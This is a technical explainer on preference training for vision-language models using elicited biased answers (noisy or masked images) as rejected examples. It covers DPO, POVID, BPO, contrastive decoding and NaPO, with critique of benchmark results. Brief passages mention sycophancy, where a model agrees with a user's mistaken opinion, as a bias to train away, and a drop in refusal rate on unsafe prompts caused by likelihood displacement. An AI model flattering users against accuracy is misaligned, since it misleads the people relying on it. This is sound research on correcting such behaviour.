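# Eliciting a model's biased default answers to use as negative training examples

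## What does it mean to train a model against its own biased answers?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model already writes fluent text, and its developers adjust it by training it on pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. One family of methods gets the worse answer from the model itself. These methods set up conditions under which the model makes a characteristic mistake, then train it away from that mistake.

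Suppose developers ask a model whether the bear in a photograph is white, but hide the photograph, which shows a polar bear. The model answers "brown" because most bears in its training text are brown. The developers then put the photograph back and build a training example from two answers to the same question, with "white" marked as better and "brown" as worse. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset along these lines in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*.

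A model's language prior is what it predicts from text statistics alone, before it takes the image or document into account. A hallucination is content that the image, document or facts do not support. A preference pair consists of a chosen answer and a rejected answer to the same prompt. A rejected answer is called an elicited negative if developers obtained it by deliberately provoking the model's bias. The same method works for other biases. To elicit sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), developers can add a user's mistaken opinion to the prompt and keep the answer that agrees with that opinion as the rejected one.

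Training on such pairs might correct the model's tendency to rely too much on its prior and too little on the picture, which produced the answer "brown". Or it might just make the word "brown" less likely. The outcome depends partly on how the training loss is calculated.

### The loss, with numbers

Most of this work uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older procedure first trained a separate reward model on human comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score. DPO needs only the pairs and two copies of the model. For one pair the loss is

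−log σ( β [ log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, including any image, y_w is the chosen ("winning") answer, and y_l is the rejected ("losing") answer. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to answer y on prompt x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training. The logarithm of their ratio, or log-ratio, measures how much training has changed an answer's probability. Zero means no change, and a positive number means the answer has become more likely. The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how closely training holds the model to the reference. With a small β, the two log-ratios must move far apart before the loss drops much. The quantity inside σ is called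 the margin.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the formula is derived from the Bradley-Terry model of choice. In that model, a judge prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r is an answer's reward. A language model that maximises reward, subject to a penalty of strength β for drifting from the reference, gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for r yields β times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels that term and leaves the margin. DPO therefore minimises the negative log-probability of the observed preference, using the language model as its own reward model.

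This example uses β = 0.1, as Zhang and colleagues did. Before the first update, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The strength of both pushes depends on β and on a gradient weight, σ(−margin), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. Both pushes act on the same θ, so the downward one can also lower the log-probability of the chosen answer. The table shows two possible outcomes for the same pair.

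| Log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

In the middle row, training has had the desired effect. The chosen answer is about 148 times (e^5) more likely than before, and the rejected answer's probability has fallen almost to zero. In the bottom row, the chosen answer is about 148 times less likely, but the loss is the same because it depends only on the gap.

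This problem occurs in practice as well as in the algebra. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. That case was harmless, since the probability went to variants such as "yes". But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) still describes DPO as prone to driving the probabilities of both answers toward zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that when both fall, the lost probability has to go to answers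 outside the pair. For example, "white" and "brown" can both become less likely while "grey" becomes more likely.

Elicited negatives may be more prone than most to likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one. Razin and colleagues traced this problem to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model, and an elicited error is often the right answer with one detail wrong. Later variants of the loss add a term to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling.

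### Where the rejected answer comes from

In the standard method, a model writes two answers to a prompt and a person marks the better one. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, describe preference data as either sampled from the reference model or produced by human annotation. Human annotation is expensive, especially when annotators must check a long caption against a picture line by line.

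Replacing the person with a stronger model makes ordinary sampling cheap, but if the model being trained hallucinates the same object in both of its answers, comparing them gives no information about that object. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason such methods need a lot of data and several rounds of training.

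Another option is to have a different model write the errors. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V insert plausible errors into correct captions. For example, it added fishing poles to a caption about two men in a small boat. This method produces many errors and makes them easy to control, but they are not the trained model's own. Yang and colleagues object that training against them raises the probability of the correct caption but does little to reduce the hallucinations the trained model tends to produce. They call these rejected answers off-policy, whereas on-policy text is text to which the model already gives more than a negligible probability before training. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) likewise reports that the hallucinations that dominated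 a model's output before off-policy training still dominated it afterward.

Elicited negatives are an attempt to get the model's own errors without waiting for them to turn up or paying someone to find them. Zhou and colleagues in fact used both kinds, adding noise to images in a second stage so that the model would make its own mistakes. (Yang and colleagues file the whole method under injected errors, which undersells that second half.)

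Developers can elicit a biased answer to use as a negative example in three ways. The first is to corrupt the input. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) did this by adding random noise to the numerical representation of an image until the model's answers drifted toward what is common in text. Developers can also hide the evidence entirely, as in the bear example. Or they can leave the evidence intact and steer the model toward the bias with an instruction, a misleading cue or a direct change to its internal activity.

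*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) includes a clear example of steering, used as a baseline for other methods. The chosen answer is the model's response to a clean prompt, and the rejected answer is its response to a wrapped prompt, which is the same request with an added cue that should not change the answer. Training then pairs both answers with the wrapped prompt. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026), which studies models that write out their reasoning, combines routes by manipulating both image and text to elicit reasoning with many hallucinations.

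None of these methods guarantees a bad answer. A model that can't see a photograph of a *brown* bear will still answer "brown", which is correct in this case, so the pair teaches the model to disprefer a true statement. Zhang and colleagues treat such cases as label noise and give suspect pairs less influence. An elicited negative also may not be on-policy for the prompt that training attaches it to, even though the model wrote it, because an answer that is likely without the image may be unlikely with it.

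### What would count as correcting a cause

If the model says "brown" less often after training, it may be relying more on the image, or it may only have learned that "brown" is the rejected answer. Five checks help distinguish these explanations.

The provoked errors should resemble the ones the model makes unprovoked, but they may not. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examined hallucinated attributes, such as colours and materials, in three models. A classifier using only the strength of the language prior predicted which answers would be hallucinations with 58.5–59.0% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. If the prior explains so little, hiding the image may provoke different errors from the ones users encounter.

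*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) compared sources of negatives while keeping the rest of the training pipeline fixed. Accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, rose from 0.842 to 0.849 with negatives based on the language prior and to 0.881 with negatives based on visual errors. But GPT-5.5 wrote the captions in the language-prior condition, so the result is stronger evidence against using another model's errors than against using errors elicited from the model being trained.

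The improvement should also appear on intact inputs, since noise was only used to provoke the error, and on unfamiliar subjects. A model trained on many pictures of polar bears may have learned that bears are white, and a photograph of a grizzly would reveal this.

A third check is to remove the evidence from the training data and see whether the gain disappears, as it should. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small image-and-text model on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The version trained without images did about as well on a hallucination benchmark, or even slightly better, so the original training had not taught the model to read images. Wang and colleagues call this an unconditional preference, meaning that the model learns to prefer one text over another regardless of the image. They used ordinary preference pairs, so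 their finding doesn't show that elicited negatives cause the same problem, but it can't be ruled out for a given method without this comparison.

Then there is the matter of what the provocation adds. Every preference pair also contains a good answer, and the model could learn from that alone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers and uses no rejected ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines how well DPO works. When they held the chosen answers fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance changed little. They also derived the distribution that DPO aims at if it fits its data perfectly and the two answers in a pair are independent draws:

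π_DPO(y | x) ∝ ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x)

Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of the chosen and rejected answers. If β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, π_l cancels π_ref, leaving π_w, the same target as SFT on the chosen answers.

The cancellation fails with elicited negatives. The rejected answers now come from the reference model given a damaged prompt, x̃, and the target becomes proportional to π_w(y | x) · π_ref(y | x) / π_ref(y | x̃). The extra factor, π_ref(y | x) / π_ref(y | x̃), is large for answers that the evidence made more likely and small for answers the model would have given without it. In theory, then, elicitation contributes something that SFT cannot, but how much is less clear. If the chosen answers never call a polar bear brown, π_w is already close to zero for that answer, and the factor has almost nothing left to reduce.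 However, real training, with few examples and small updates, is far from the ideal the formula assumes, so training explicitly against a persistent error might matter more than the formula implies. Settling this requires comparing elicited negatives with both SFT and ordinary negatives, using the same chosen answers.

Finally, the training should not introduce unwanted behaviour. DPO picks up any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers, including unintended ones. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), where the chosen answers were short and the rejected ones long, the starting model already skipped its reasoning and answered in 28 words, and ordinary DPO cut that to 15. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that pairs on neutral subjects could make a model more sycophantic, depending on which models had written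 the chosen and rejected answers. Elicited pairs are prone to this problem. For example, Pi and colleagues paired captions by GPT-4V with captions that a weaker model wrote from a degraded image. These captions differ in author and polish as well as accuracy, and the loss rewards the model for reproducing all of these differences.

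## How does corrupting an image provoke hallucinations, and does training on them help?

A vision-language model converts a picture into a list of vectors, called an embedding, and feeds them to a language model alongside the words of the prompt. The language model uses both to write its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Adding noise to the picture degrades the visual information but leaves the words intact, so the words should have more influence on the answer.

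Corrupting an image would expose an ideal predictor's language prior, because the predictor would average its predictions over every photograph that could lie beneath the noise. If a photograph of a bear has only light noise, almost all the candidates still show a bear, and "bear" remains the most likely word. With heavier noise, the candidates also include people, dogs and cars, roughly in proportion to how common they are in the training data, and the most common starts to dominate the prediction. When only noise is left, the average is the prior. But developers don't train real models to average in this way, so we need measurements to find out whether the models do anything similar.

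Pi and colleagues made one such measurement while developing Bootstrapped Preference Optimization (BPO). They added increasing amounts of random noise to the embedding of a picture of a bear and tracked the likelihood of the next word. As the noise grew, "bear" became less likely, while "person", "man", "people" and "woman" became more likely and eventually overtook it. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, had found the same pattern after adding noise to pixels. As they added noise to a photograph of a black banana, "black" became less likely relative to "yellow" and "green". Across multiple photographs, noise also made models more often hallucinate objects that are common in MSCOCO, a widely used photo collection, and objects that often appear next to a dining table.

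The results in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) fit the averaging account less well. Yin and colleagues gave noisy images to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and asked it the yes-or-no questions of the POPE benchmark. On one subset, its accuracy fell from 87.1% to 76.7%, mostly because it overlooked objects that were there rather than inventing objects. Its share of "yes" answers fell from 39.2% to 28.2%. When asked how many uncut fruits a picture contained, it answered three, then two, then zero as the noise increased. The researchers conclude that noisy images do not induce hallucinations at all.

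This seems too strong for captions. A model that detects nothing can answer "no" to a question about a chair, but a caption has to mention something, and common objects are the easiest guesses. The finding still matters for building training pairs. If the prompts are yes-or-no questions, many of the elicited negative examples will be mistaken "no" answers, and training against them may teach the model just to say "yes".

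### POVID: a rejected answer built token by token

Zhou and colleagues call their method POVID (Preference Optimization in VLLM with AI-Generated Dispreferences). Its first stage trains LLaVA-1.5-7B on 17,000 pairs with GPT-4V's inserted errors, and its second adds the model's own errors from noisy images. With v as the original image, the image after k steps of noise is

v_k = √(ξ̄_k) · v + √(1 − ξ̄_k) · ε

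Here ε is random Gaussian noise of the same size as the image, and ξ̄_k is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as k grows. When ξ̄_k is 0.75, the image is scaled to 87% and the noise to 50%. When ξ̄_k is 0.1, the image is scaled to 32% and the noise to 95%.

The model doesn't write a free caption of the noisy image. At each position i, it receives the noisy image and the first i − 1 tokens of the *chosen* answer, and its likeliest next token becomes token i of the rejected answer:

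y_n,i = the token t with the highest π_θ(t | x̃, y_w,<i)

The prompt x̃ contains the noisy image, and y_w,<i is the chosen answer before position i. Suppose the chosen answer mentions "a knife and a plate". After "knife and a", the model given the noisy image may predict "fork", so "fork" goes into the rejected answer. The context for the next position still contains "plate", which prevents one error from leading to another. The two answers therefore agree where grammar determines the next word and differ mainly where the next word depends on the image.

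One drawback of this method is that the model would never write the rejected answer on its own, since the words after "fork" continue a sentence about a plate. The heavy overlap between the two answers may also lead to likelihood displacement. However, the model generates the negatives during training, so they stay current as it changes.

POVID puts both kinds of rejected answer into one loss:

−log σ( α log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β₁ log[π_θ(y_t | x) / π_ref(y_t | x)] − β₂ log[π_θ(y_n | x̃) / π_ref(y_n | x̃)] )

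The answer y_t contains GPT-4V's errors, y_n comes from the noisy image, and α, β₁ and β₂ are weights. The last term scores y_n with the *noisy* image still in the prompt, so the loss lowers the probability of "fork" when the picture is blurred. Any benefit for clear pictures has to carry over through the shared model parameters. The loss also no longer follows from the Bradley-Terry model, because the prompt-only terms can't cancel when the answers have different prompts. BPO avoids both problems by scoring both answers with the clean image, as in the polar bear example.

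Zhou and colleagues tested each kind of negative example separately. In the table, CHAIR_S is the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object, and CHAIR_i is the percentage of object mentions that are wrong, so lower is better for both. POPE scores are percent accuracy.

| Rejected answers used | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_i | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 |
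| GPT-4V's errors only | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.04 |
| Noisy images only | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.19 |
| Both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.90 |

Training only on the errors that noisy images provoked in the model removed about a quarter of the faulty captions, and adding them to errors written by GPT-4V helped further. But GPT-4V's errors alone helped more than the model's own did. This seems to conflict with the claim by Yang and colleagues that off-policy errors do little to reduce a model's hallucinations. The comparison may be uneven, though, because the full method makes three passes through the data on GPT-4V's errors and only one on the noisy images.

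The POVID paper says image distortion improved results on every benchmark, but POPE accuracy fell slightly when Zhou and colleagues used distortion alone. The ablation also seems to use the wrong starting scores for four general benchmarks, since they match those of a model trained on a different preference dataset, not those of LLaVA-1.5. Compared with LLaVA-1.5's own scores, using noisy images alone raised results on these benchmarks by 0.1 to 3.5 points.

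A later test of the whole method found a much smaller benefit. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, ran the public POVID model on 500 MSCOCO images and found that it improved CHAIR_i by only 0.72 points, compared with the 7.3 that Zhou and colleagues reported. Different test conditions may explain some of this gap, since the untrained model also scored differently (14.4 instead of 12.7), but the gap is large, at about 6.6 points.

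### BPO: how much comes from the noise?

BPO uses more data than POVID. Pi and colleagues took about 168,000 existing examples as chosen answers: 57,906 detailed captions by GPT-4V, 55,445 questions about images containing text, and 54,359 conversations from LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset made to train the original LLaVA. Some of the rejected answers came from noisy embeddings. For others, the language model inside LLaVA rewrote the chosen answer with plausible errors, such as a different colour for an apple.

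After this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 31.7 to 36.8 on MM-Vet, a test of skills such as recognition, reading text and spatial reasoning. This matched the 13-billion-parameter version without the training. On Object HalBench, which tests image descriptions, the share of answers containing a hallucination fell from 45.9% to 31.9%, and the share of object mentions that were wrong fell from 23.7% to 15.1%. The larger model improved by similar amounts.

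Lower hallucination rates can mislead, because a model can also lower its rate by mentioning fewer things. Lee examined four preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, not including BPO, and all four named fewer of the objects really present. Lee then made the original model, without preference training, stop earlier by raising the probability of the token that ends an answer, until it named as few real objects as each preference-trained version. For three of the four, this alone reproduced 58–86% of the improvement in CHAIR_i. Pi and colleagues do not report how many real objects BPO's descriptions include, so early stopping could account for part of its drop on Object HalBench, though it is a poor explanation for its rise on MM-Vet.

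Pi and colleagues also trained the same model by SFT on the chosen answers alone, and it reached 33.3 on MM-Vet. Taken at face value, this means the rejected answers contributed 3.5 of the 5.1 points gained with BPO. The 13-billion-parameter model shows a similar split, scoring 36.8 before training, 38.3 after SFT and 41.4 after BPO. BPO stayed ahead of SFT at every dataset size they tried. However, the SFT baseline was at some disadvantage because almost a third of the chosen answers came from LLaVA-Instruct, which LLaVA's developers had already used for SFT, so the model had less to learn from them.

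This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because BPO used the rewritten answers too. A separate ablation comes closer: the model scored 34.3 when the only negatives were answers from noisy images, and 32.4 when they were its ordinary answers to clean images. If the training conditions matched those of the SFT run, negatives from noisy images beat SFT by one point, and ordinary negatives did worse than SFT.

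These differences are too small to be strong evidence. Pi and colleagues say MM-Vet has 128 tasks, so 1.9 points equals two or three fully correct answers. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the scores have no error bars. If each task were simply right or wrong, a score of about 33% on 128 tasks would have a standard error of around 4 points. Comparing two models on the same tasks reduces this uncertainty, but a 1.9-point difference could still easily be due to chance. The full method's 5.1-point gain is more reliable, mostly because results also improved with the larger model and on the other benchmarks.

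The breakdown by skill gives another reason for doubt. If provoking the prior taught the model to look at the picture, recognition and spatial reasoning should benefit. But noisy-image negatives improved these by only 0.3 and 0.2 points over ordinary negatives, compared with 3.3 points in knowledge and 5.8 in maths. Both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 score 7.7 in maths, before and after SFT, which suggests that the category has so few questions that one lucky answer can change the score a lot.

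Pi and colleagues also found that the log-probability of the rejected answers fell steadily during training, while that of the chosen answers stayed roughly level. BPO therefore seems to have avoided severe likelihood displacement. But almost all of the learning consisted of making the rejected answers less likely, so it is unclear whether the model learned to use the image.

### The dose

What the model learns from a rejected answer depends on how much noise was added to the image. With too little noise, the model can still recognise what the image shows, and the pair penalises a correct answer, as with the brown bear. Pi and colleagues did not filter out low-quality pairs, which they list as a limitation.

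With too much noise, the answer has nothing to do with the picture. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a moderate amount of noise makes "fork" more likely than the correct "plate", but with more noise the model starts to describe the noise itself, and "pixel" becomes more likely than either. The averaging account fails here, since an ideal predictor would recognise noise as noise. The resulting training pair is also useless, because a model looking at a clean photograph of a table would not say "pixel" anyway. Zhou and colleagues advise keeping the image easy for a person to recognise, and they settled on 500 steps.

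A single noise level is unlikely to suit every image. Noise that hides a fork may leave a bear clearly visible, so the same level will be too strong for some details and too weak for others, sometimes within one caption.

The best available comparison of noise levels concerns a method that involves no training. Leng and colleagues varied the number of noise steps and measured the total score on the hallucination questions of MME, a broad vision benchmark. The score was 587 with 200 steps, 592 with 500, 579 with 700 and 558 with 999. Standard deviations were as high as 36, and the 500-step setting scored 605 in their main results. These results are weak evidence that very heavy noise lowers the score, and they don't establish a precise optimum.

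Step counts aren't comparable across papers because the noise added per step can vary. The per-step rates printed by Leng and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues would erase the picture long before step 500 if taken literally, so anyone repeating this work needs the noise schedule from the code.

### Subtracting the noisy prediction instead

Leng and colleagues used noisy images to correct a model while it writes, without changing its weights. In visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the model processes both the clean image v and a noisy copy ṽ at every token. The method then combines the two sets of logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

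score(y) = (1 + α) · logit(y | v) − α · logit(y | ṽ)

Tokens that score well only because of the prior should score about as well with the noisy image, while tokens that depend on the picture should score lower. The subtraction therefore favors the tokens that depend on the picture.

In terms of probabilities, VCD multiplies p(y | v) by ( p(y | v) / p(y | ṽ) )^α. With α = 1, this is the same factor that elicited negatives contribute to DPO's ideal target when β = 1. Tests of VCD are therefore relevant to training too, because they show whether the difference between predictions from the clean and noisy images favors correct answers.

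Leng and colleagues tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B by having the model pick its answers at random according to their probabilities, which is a poor way to answer yes-or-no questions. On one POPE subset, VCD raised accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7%. When the model always gave its most likely answer, the gain was smaller, from 87.1% to 88.5%.

Yin and colleagues then explained most of what remained. Noisy images push the model toward "no", so subtracting their predictions pushes it toward "yes". This helped on this subset because the model had been saying "yes" too rarely. Forcing a "yes" whenever the two answers were close in probability worked better than VCD (89.6% against 88.6% in their runs). On a subset where the model already said "yes" too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. It also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

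Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, measured how often the correction favours the right answer. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about objects in photographs, with wrong options that included objects that often appear alongside those shown, and compared the logits before applying any other part of the decoding method. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the noisy prediction favoured the true object over the false ones on only 41.6% of the single-answer questions. It corrected 62 answers but made 100 correct ones wrong, so accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. Tripling α lowered accuracy to 63.3%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the subtraction favoured the true object on 60.8% of questions, but accuracy still fell.

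This is the most direct evidence against the idea that noise isolates the language prior. It suggests that any gains POVID and BPO make from noisy images may come from something other than a clean separation of the prior from visual evidence. It doesn't refute either method, because their training data are largely captions and longer answers and their real training is far from the ideal case.

Applying noise everywhere may be the problem. Chen and colleagues also tested AvisC, which selectively alters the model's internal representation of the image according to where attention falls. Its correction favoured the true object on 98.3% of questions and raised accuracy to 83.1%.

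*Breaking the Illusion* (Jiang, An et al., 2026) applies the same principle to noise by removing only the minimal evidence for an answer. A separate model, BLIP, maps which parts of the image relate to the question, producing one map per layer. The method takes the lowest value across all layers at each point, so a region counts as evidence only if every layer marks it. It adds noise to those regions using POVID's formula and leaves the rest of the image alone. If the question is about a frisbee, the noise hides the frisbee but not its surroundings, which should draw out whatever the model expects to find there. The method then subtracts the model's prediction for the noised image and adds its prediction for a version with the evidence amplified.

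On the hardest POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 78.5% unaided and 81.1% with VCD, which adds noise to the whole image. It scored 82.2% when Jiang and colleagues used targeted noise instead and subtracted only the resulting minimal-evidence prediction. Amplifying the evidence without subtracting anything gave 83.1%, and doing both gave 84.0%. Jiang and colleagues did no training, but targeted noise looks like a natural way to elicit negative training examples, because it would remove an object such as a fork while leaving the table recognizable.

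Training does have a practical advantage over all of these decoding methods, because its extra computation happens only once, before the model is used. VCD has to process a second image for every answer, and *ClearSight* (2025) lists the extra inference time as one of VCD's two main drawbacks, along with less coherent text.

### Newer models

The main results for POVID and BPO come from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, and nobody seems to have directly repeated either experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Seeing Through the Chain*, which extends the method to reasoning models, a newer kind of model, and masks random parts of the image instead of adding noise. One part of its loss compares good and bad reasoning, and another compares whole outputs, including the final answer. It doesn't test whether the original experiments would show the same gains on newer models.

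Newer models may have less room to improve. Jiang and colleagues also tried their decoding method on Qwen3VL-2B, a much smaller but more recent model than LLaVA-1.5-7B. It scored 86.5% on the hardest POPE questions without the method and 87.3% with it.

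## What happens when the evidence is hidden or the model cannot read it?

Noise leaves some of the image visible, and how much varies from one image to the next. Developers can avoid choosing a noise level by removing the image, so that only the words influence the answer. They can also leave the evidence in the prompt and disable the parts of the model that read it. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) keeps the image and searches for the noise that makes the chosen answer least likely.

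### Masking the picture or the question

Zhang and colleagues, who hid the photograph of the polar bear, also tried hiding the question. They started from RLAIF-V, an existing set of preference pairs about images, and had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer every prompt twice more, once with the image replaced by mask tokens and once with the question masked. Hiding the image produced "language-biased" answers such as "brown", and hiding the question produced "vision-biased" ones. A model that receives a picture of a house, but not the question "Is the house on the left side?", will probably describe the whole scene. That description may be accurate, so rejecting it mostly teaches the model to answer the question it was asked. The finished dataset, RLAIF-V-Bias, has three rejected answers for each chosen one, made up of the original rejected answer and the two elicited ones.

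A missing picture is an unfamiliar input, so the model may not fall back on its prior. In *VLind-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried using a plain single-colour picture to represent a missing one. They report that this didn't work and that some commercial models returned error messages.

Some masked answers are also right by luck, as when the hidden photograph shows a brown bear. This should happen most with common subjects, because the prior gets those right. Zhang and colleagues kept the resulting mislabelled pairs and changed the loss to reduce the damage from wrong labels, a method they called Noise-Aware Preference Optimization (NaPO).

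### A loss that tolerates wrong labels

For a pair with margin m, the same quantity that DPO uses, the NaPO loss is

(1 − σ(m)^q) / q

where q is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches −log σ(m), which is DPO. When q = 1, it becomes 1 − σ(m), the mean absolute error, which resists wrong labels but learns slowly. The DPO loss grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative, whereas the NaPO loss never exceeds 1/q.

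The difference is easier to see in the gradient weight, which sets how strongly each pair affects the model's update. Differentiating the loss gives a weight of σ(m)^q · σ(−m), compared with σ(−m) for DPO.

| Margin | DPO (q near 0) | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.304 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.105 |

If the rest of the training data trains the model to rely more on photographs, "brown" becomes more likely for the brown bear, even though it is the rejected answer in that pair, and the pair's margin turns negative. DPO gives such pairs the most weight, while NaPO with a high q gives them little. But NaPO then also gives little weight to correctly labelled pairs that are difficult for the model.

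Zhang and colleagues adjust q during training with the formula

q = 1 − σ(α · ψ)

Here ψ is the average margin in the current batch and α is a scaling constant. When the average margin is zero, q is 0.5, and as the margin grows, q falls toward the value that gives DPO. They based this rule on 100 elicited answers they labelled by hand, among which the lucky answers generally had smaller margins. For language-biased answers, but not vision-biased ones, they divide each log-ratio by the answer's length before computing ψ. When they trained on language-biased answers without dividing by length, one of their main scores fell from 36.4 to 22.2.

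Because q comes from a batch average, it can't identify an individual lucky answer in the batch. Only the factor σ(m)^q distinguishes between pairs in the same batch. The full method weights the losses for the three kinds of rejected answer in proportion to their margins and keeps ordinary DPO for the original pairs.

### Which part of the method helped?

The main test was VLind-Bench, which uses generated pictures that contradict common sense, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. In its language-prior test, the model must label "The Statue of Liberty is holding a sword" true and "The Statue of Liberty is holding a torch" false. The commonsense-bias test adds a written description of the scene, so a model can pass without reading the picture. Failing it suggests a reluctance to contradict common sense in any medium. (Zhang and colleagues treat this second test as a measure of vision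 bias, which is not what Lee and colleagues designed it for.)

All results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Higher is better in the two VLind-Bench columns. The last column gives the percentage of answers on Object HalBench that contain a hallucination, so lower is better.

| Training | Commonsense bias | Language prior | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6 |
| DPO, original data | 39.4 | 25.4 | 32.0 |
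| NaPO, original data | 48.3 | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| DPO, biased data added | 43.4 | 32.2 | 29.0 |
| Full method, original volume | 51.3 | 40.9 | 28.3 |
| Full method | 58.9 | 44.0 | 25.7 |

Adding the elicited negatives while keeping ordinary DPO raised the two VLind-Bench scores by 4.0 and 6.8 points. That comparison tests the data without the new loss, but the expanded dataset has three times as many pairs. To test whether the extra volume explained the improvement, Zhang and colleagues trained each batch on just one randomly chosen kind of rejected answer, which kept the number of pairs the same as in the original data. The scores were still 11.9 and 15.5 points above DPO on the original data. Extra volume therefore can't explain most of the full method's advantage, though this run also used the new loss for the elicited pairs.

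The full method beat ordinary DPO on the same biased data by 15.5 and 11.8 points. This gap measures the effect of changing the loss, but part of it seems to come from how the three losses are weighted. Without that weighting, the method scored 50.0 and 38.2, so NaPO itself may account for only about 6 points on each test.

The most informative run, which Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix, used NaPO on the original data, without elicited negatives. It cut hallucinated answers to 26.7%, one point higher than with the full method, but the language-prior score worsened from 25.4 to 22.3. So the new loss seems to explain most of the further drop in hallucinations, and the elicited negatives seem to matter mainly for pictures that contradict common sense.

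If hiding the image works as intended, language-biased answers should improve the language-prior score the most. Trained with language-biased answers but no vision-biased ones, the model scored 40.4 on commonsense bias and 36.4 on language prior. With only the vision-biased answers added, it scored 62.3 on commonsense bias, but the paper gives two language-prior scores for what appears to be the same run, 31.4 in one table and 41.4 in another. If 41.4 is correct, hiding the question reduced reliance on the prior more than hiding the image did, which would count against the intended explanation.

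### What a score of zero means

The untrained model probably scored 0.0 because it gave the same reply to every statement, not because it depended completely on the prior. Lee and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B also scored 0.0 on common sense with ordinary pictures and on a basic perception test, in which it had to say whether the Statue of Liberty or an umbrella was in the picture. To pass any of these tests, a model must label one statement true and the other false, so a model that always gives the same reply scores zero, while one that guesses at random scores 25%.

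Part of the rise from zero may therefore come from learning to answer true-or-false questions at all. DPO on the original data reached a language-prior score of 25.4, about the same as coin-flipping. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained by RLAIF-V's developers, which scored 35.7 on the language-prior test even though it passed only 8.3% of the perception tests. Training with Wang and colleagues' mDPO loss cut hallucinated answers to 35.3% but left both VLind-Bench scores below 1, which also suggests that these scores depend heavily on the form of the reply.

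Lee and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommend a score that counts only items where the model has passed the easier tests. The baseline figures that Zhang and colleagues report match the simpler accuracy score instead.

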